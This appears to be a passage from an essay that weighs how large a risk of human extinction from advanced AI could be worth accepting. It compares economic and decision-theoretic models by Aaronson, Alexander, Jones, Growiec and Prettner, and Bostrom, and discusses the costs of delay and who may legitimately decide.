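People alive today have about 40 years left on average, and a forty-ninth of that is ten months. If only people alive today count, someone who shares Aaronson's limit should think the answers to humanity's greatest questions are worth ten months of life to the average person. At $14.2 million per life, the answers would have to be worth at least $290,000 to each American.

Aaronson might well accept that risk to learn the true quantum theory of gravity or what preceded the Big Bang. Most people probably wouldn't, and the risk would be easier to defend if the benefits also included cures for diseases. The limit on acceptable risk should also fall as people find answers safely, because answers they already have are no longer part of the gain.

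Counting future generations can lower the limit much further. With 100 trillion future lives, the loss from extinction is about 12,000 times as large as when only people alive today count. If only people alive today gain from the answers, the limit is 1/(1 + 49 × 12,000), or about 2 in a million. But later generations would have the answers too. If each of them gains as much as people today, the gain and the loss both grow 12,000-fold and the limit stays at 0.02. The right limit is probably in between, because people would eventually find many of the answers without taking the risk. If that took another thousand years, only people who lived before then would benefit from the gamble, and the limit would be about 1 in 49,000.

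All of this assumes that humanity is safe if it refuses the gamble. Aaronson doesn't think so. He gives AI at least as good a chance of playing a central part in saving humanity as in destroying it. Let *b* be the risk from everything else if nobody builds AI, and *b*′ the risk from everything else if AI is built and doesn't itself cause a catastrophe. Building it is then worthwhile when

*p* < 1 − [(1 − *b*)/(1 − *b*′)] × [*L*/(*L* + *B*)].

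If AI reduces the other risks from 5% to 3%, and the loss is still 49 times the gain, the limit on AI's own risk rises from 2% to 4%. If counting future generations makes *B* negligible, the limit is 2.1%, almost the same as the two percentage points of other risk that AI removes. Someone who counts future generations can therefore just ask whether AI lowers the total risk.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner doubt that AI could remove enough other risk to matter. They think humanity would last at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural dangers, and that nuclear and biological weapons reduce this by a factor of perhaps ten to a hundred. They expect humanity to last only decades with AI that isn't guaranteed to be safe, so they see the other dangers as trivial by comparison. But 300,000 years divided by a hundred is 3,000 years, which means a risk of about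 3% a century, and that isn't trivial to someone who puts the risk from AI at 2%. Growiec and Prettner also warn that AI could add to the other dangers, for instance by designing deadly pathogens.

### Kelly betting and repeated risks

Scott Alexander objects to staking everything on a gamble, even a very good one. He imagines a gambler with $1,000 who can bet on a coin flip once a day, double or nothing, and guesses right 75% of the time. Each dollar he bets returns $1.50 on average. If he bets everything every day, after five days he will have about $7,600 on average, but there is a 76% chance he will have nothing.

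The Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, avoids this by maximizing the long-run growth rate of the gambler's money. If the gambler bets a fraction *f* each day, that rate is

0.75 ln(1 + *f*) + 0.25 ln(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* is one half. The money then grows by about 14% a day in the long run. Alexander thinks new technology is a great bet that humanity should keep making, because it has mostly recovered from its losses, such as leaded gasoline and thalidomide. But a technology that could kill everyone puts the whole stake on the table. If humanity tried ten of those, each with an even chance of disaster, its chance of surviving them all would be 1 in 1,024.

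The usual reply is that the Kelly criterion maximizes expected utility only for someone whose utility is the logarithm of their wealth. A gambler who values every dollar equally should bet everything every day, however likely ruin becomes. Taken literally, logarithmic utility is also too strict, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no gain could justify even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything. Alexander doesn't go that far. He accepts that the first vaccination carried some minute risk of creating a pathogen that killed everybody, and he would find a world that never tried AI depressing. He therefore can't use the Kelly criterion to decide how small a chance of extinction must be to be acceptable. Humanity would also remain exposed to war and disease if it refused AI, so refusing isn't like leaving the casino.

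His argument is stronger as a warning about taking such risks repeatedly. The chance of surviving ten independent 2% risks is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. For 35 such risks, it is 49%.

Someone who accepts any gamble that just breaks even would take all 35. Each success makes the world one forty-ninth better than it was before, so the whole series offers a 49% chance of a world about twice as good as ours and a 51% chance of extinction. This has the same expected value as refusing every gamble, but few people would be indifferent between the two. Anyone who would refuse the series should apply their limit on risk to the series as a whole. If ten gambles are to carry a total risk of 2%, each can carry only about 0.2%.

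The risks from successive AI models aren't fully independent. If ten models each carry a 2% risk but would all fail for the same reason or not at all, surviving the first means surviving the rest, and the total risk stays at 2%. If the risks were independent, the total would be about 18%. The actual total lies between these figures, and companies can't assume it is only 2% when each model can do things the last one couldn't.

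### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones has asked how much risk faster economic growth could justify. In the simpler of two models in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he supposes that each year of using advanced AI permanently raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, six times average consumption. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as a permanent 6% cut in consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so the first year of AI is worth the risk. At a 2% yearly chance, the equivalent cut is 12%, and society should never switch the AI on.

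As people get richer, their lives become more valuable relative to another dollar of consumption. At a yearly risk of 1%, society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. The timing depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption is worth the same. Society then runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times as rich and accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. At a risk aversion of 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before. Society then stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has accepted a 4% chance of extinction.

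In Jones's other model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI. If they survive, consumption grows by 10% a year instead of 2%. Growiec and Prettner use a similar model in which growth rises from 1.75% to 30%, but only if AI takes over the main decisions, because slow human decisions would hold the economy back. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting. Jones reports no results for a risk aversion of 1.5, so those entries are calculated from his formula.

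| Risk aversion | Jones: faster growth | Jones: faster growth and half the death rate | Growiec and Prettner: faster growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 45% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 34% | 0.28% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 0.001% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | Not given |

The limits fall so quickly because utility has a ceiling once risk aversion exceeds 1. At a risk aversion of 2, Jones's assumptions imply that the average American already has six-sevenths of all the well-being that consumption could ever provide. Unlimited wealth would add the last seventh, so *B*/(*B* + *L*) is one in seven, or about 14%. Ordinary growth would eventually supply much of that gain anyway, which lowers the largest risk worth taking for unlimited wealth to 7.1%. At a risk aversion of 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and unlimited wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

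Longer lives raise the acceptable risk far more than money does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years on average instead of 100, the limit is above 25% at every level of risk aversion in the table. Jones explains that longer life and extinction are "in the same units", so the ceiling on consumption doesn't limit the benefit. In his simplest example, without discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies up to a 50% risk of extinction.

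That example assumes that as many children are born as before, so the population doubles. If the Earth can't support more people, longer lives mean fewer births, and the total number of years lived doesn't rise. Longer lives would then benefit people alive today enormously, but someone who counts the years of all generations equally would see little gain.

The very low limits in the last column are hard to accept. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the level of consumption that is barely enough to survive. Their published results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that level, so someone who spends $47,000 a year could survive on one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value for a year of life, their formula gives a limit of about 16% instead of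 0.28%.

*The Economics of p(doom)* also finds that, if AI were certain to cause extinction eventually, it would be worth building only if extinction came at least 196 years later. This is nearly the same result in another form, because at the 3% discount rate used here, everything after year 196 carries only 0.28% of the weight of the whole future.

Both papers infer how much extinction risk people should accept from how they feel about gaining or losing consumption, though Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that people may feel differently about extinction. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, so the limit would be lower for someone who thinks extinction is worse. If AI brings only wealth, a 2% estimate is close to the limit in Jones's model. It is acceptable at a risk aversion of 2 and just too high at 3.

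### Superintelligence as surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches much higher limits by counting only people who already exist. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as critics often do. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, after 40 more years on average. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them about 1,400 more years on average. Launching superintelligence would then increase life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to each life, the limit would still be 33%.

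These limits remain high even if the medical benefits are quite uncertain. If a successful launch has only a 1% chance of bringing the 1,400-year lifespan, and otherwise adds nothing, the average gain is 13.6 years and the limit is 25%. A 2% risk requires an average gain of only ten months.

The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. One commenter on the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* thinks the calculations are technically correct but depend on assuming away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and expects people to quote them in favor of speed anyway. Bostrom replies that he wouldn't defend counting only existing people as the correct view, but that it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He also writes in the paper that his analysis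 doesn't by itself support any policy.

Another critic points out that Bostrom's simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would condemn the second plan, and the first seems worse because it would probably leave no survivors. At 2%, the model would justify killing 164 million people if everyone else gained ten months of life. Bostrom answered that 97% is only the point where life expectancy stops rising, and that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting a technology go ahead. The moral difference seems real, but it depends on rights and duties that his calculations leave out. Anyone who appeals to it has to explain why those rights don't also protect people from the gamble.

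### Waiting as a third option

A patient can sometimes postpone an operation until a better surgeon is available. Jones notes that it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can be reduced, and that his limits apply only to the risk that remains. *‘The AI Dilemma’* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post, adds pauses to Jones's model. An error in its code at first hid some cases where a pause was the best choice.

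Waiting is harmful too. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI would prevent all those deaths from the day it arrived, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.76-percentage-point increase in the risk of killing 8.2 billion people. The delay is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces the risk by more than that. AI's other benefits add little to this. If their total value is a forty-ninth of the harm of extinction and they arrive evenly over 40 years, a year's delay loses a fortieth of them, equivalent to another 0.05 points of risk.

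| Cost of waiting one year | Whose lives count | Fall in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| 62 million deaths, all preventable by AI | People alive today | 0.76 points |
| 6.2 million deaths, if AI could prevent a tenth of them | People alive today | 0.08 points |
| 62 million deaths, all preventable by AI | 100 trillion future people as well | 0.00006 points, or 1 in 1.6 million |
| Exposure to other existential risks of 2% a century, which AI would have ended | Anyone | 0.02 points, or 1 in 5,000 |

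In the first row, a 2% risk justifies waiting at most about two years and seven months, because the deaths during a longer wait would outweigh the benefit of removing the risk entirely. The last row applies to someone who counts future generations. *B* is negligible to them, so waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk from AI falls faster than the other risks accumulate.

These two views can lead to opposite decisions on the same facts. Suppose AI would carry a 2% risk if people launched it today, and safety research halves that risk every ten years. In the first year the risk falls by only 0.13 percentage points. Someone who counts only people alive today, and expects AI to prevent every death, should launch immediately. Someone who counts future generations, and puts other existential risks at 2% a century, should wait almost 28 years, until the risk from AI is about 0.3%. If those other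 risks are larger or safety research is slower, that person should accept a higher risk from AI. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity.

Bostrom's basic model justifies even less waiting than the first row of the table. It assumes everyone has a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, which would mean 205 million deaths in the first year of waiting, over three times the real number. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the risk falls at a rate of about 2.4 percentage points a year. For a 2% risk, research would have to cut it by more than about 70% a year. Delay is justified in the model at higher risks. In one set of results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where safety research cuts the risk by 10% of its level each year, the best wait is eight months if the initial risk is 20% and more than nine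 years if it is 50%.

Bostrom expects a delay to be most useful late in development. Before anyone has built a system capable of becoming superintelligent, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Afterward they can test the system itself, so the risk may fall quickly for a few months and then more slowly. He therefore favors moving fast at first and pausing briefly before full deployment. This works only if whoever has the system is willing to stop when using it would be most profitable. He also lists ways a pause could backfire. For instance, work might move to less careful developers, or computers might keep improving during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI's abilities when it ends.

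The same calculation applies to a delay at a single company. Suppose a leading AI company puts off training its next model by six weeks to improve its security and its alignment (how well the model's goals match what people intend). If this postponed all of AI's benefits by six weeks, and those benefits included preventing every death, 7.1 million more people would die. To make up for that, the delay would have to reduce the risk by 0.087 percentage points, or 1 in 1,150. That is about 4% of a 2% risk, which is a lot to expect from six weeks' work at one company.

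The loss is much smaller if other companies keep training their own models in the meantime. If the benefits then arrive only three days later, the loss is at most about half a million lives, and the delay has to cut the risk by only 1 in 16,000 to make up for it. A reduction of that size seems plausible if the company uses the time to fix real weaknesses.

### Who may accept the risk?

Nobody can opt out of a gamble with human extinction the way a heart patient can refuse surgery, and people have good reasons to disagree about whether to take that gamble.

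The risk a person should accept depends partly on age. If successful AI would add 20 years to every life, someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67%, while someone with 60 years left should accept only up to 25%. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than people who are comfortable now. Wealth also matters in Jones's model, where the average American with a risk aversion of 2 would let AI start at a yearly extinction risk of up to 1.7%. Someone with half as much to spend would accept up to 4%, and someone with twice as much would accept only up to 0.8%.

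By that reasoning, the rich people who run AI companies ought to be unusually cautious, but they also stand to gain more than anyone else in profit, influence and fame. If most people's limit is a 2% risk, the limit for someone who would lose as much in a catastrophe but gain ten times as much from success is 10/(10 + 49), or about 17%. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders and company heads to make the decision, and think their careers suggest "exceptionally low aversion to existential risk". Rivalry may push these people to gamble even if they would rather wait. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* points out that better safety techniques may encourage selfish developers to launch sooner, so spreading those techniques won't always reduce the risk.

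When people asked who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models, Aaronson asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power and cars. The comparison is fair for a chatbot that might put people out of work. It is weaker for a system with a 2% chance of killing everyone, because people could restrict cars after seeing their effects. Aaronson also asked by what right anyone could take AI away once people had seen what it can do. That question is harder to dismiss, because a ban would harm people who never agreed to it, including patients who might have lived.

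Unanimous consent is therefore impossible, whatever humanity does. More than half the economists in Chanel's survey refused a one-in-a-billion chance of death for a large sum of money, so some people would certainly refuse 2%, and nobody can ask future generations. Compensation doesn't solve the problem. Workers in dangerous jobs choose those jobs and earn extra pay for the risk. At the rate those workers earn, a company that exposed every American to a 2% risk of death would owe them about $97 trillion, and it would still not have the consent of the rest of the world.

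In other dangerous industries, governments set the acceptable risk on behalf of the people exposed to it, and companies have to show that they stay within it. A government can do this for AI without everyone's consent, because voters can remove it and courts can review its decisions. But no single country's voters can authorize a risk to other countries, so a limit on extinction risk needs international agreement. A company has a much weaker claim to decide, even if its leaders sincerely believe the gamble is good for humanity, because they answer mainly to shareholders, who would receive a much larger share of the gain than of the loss.
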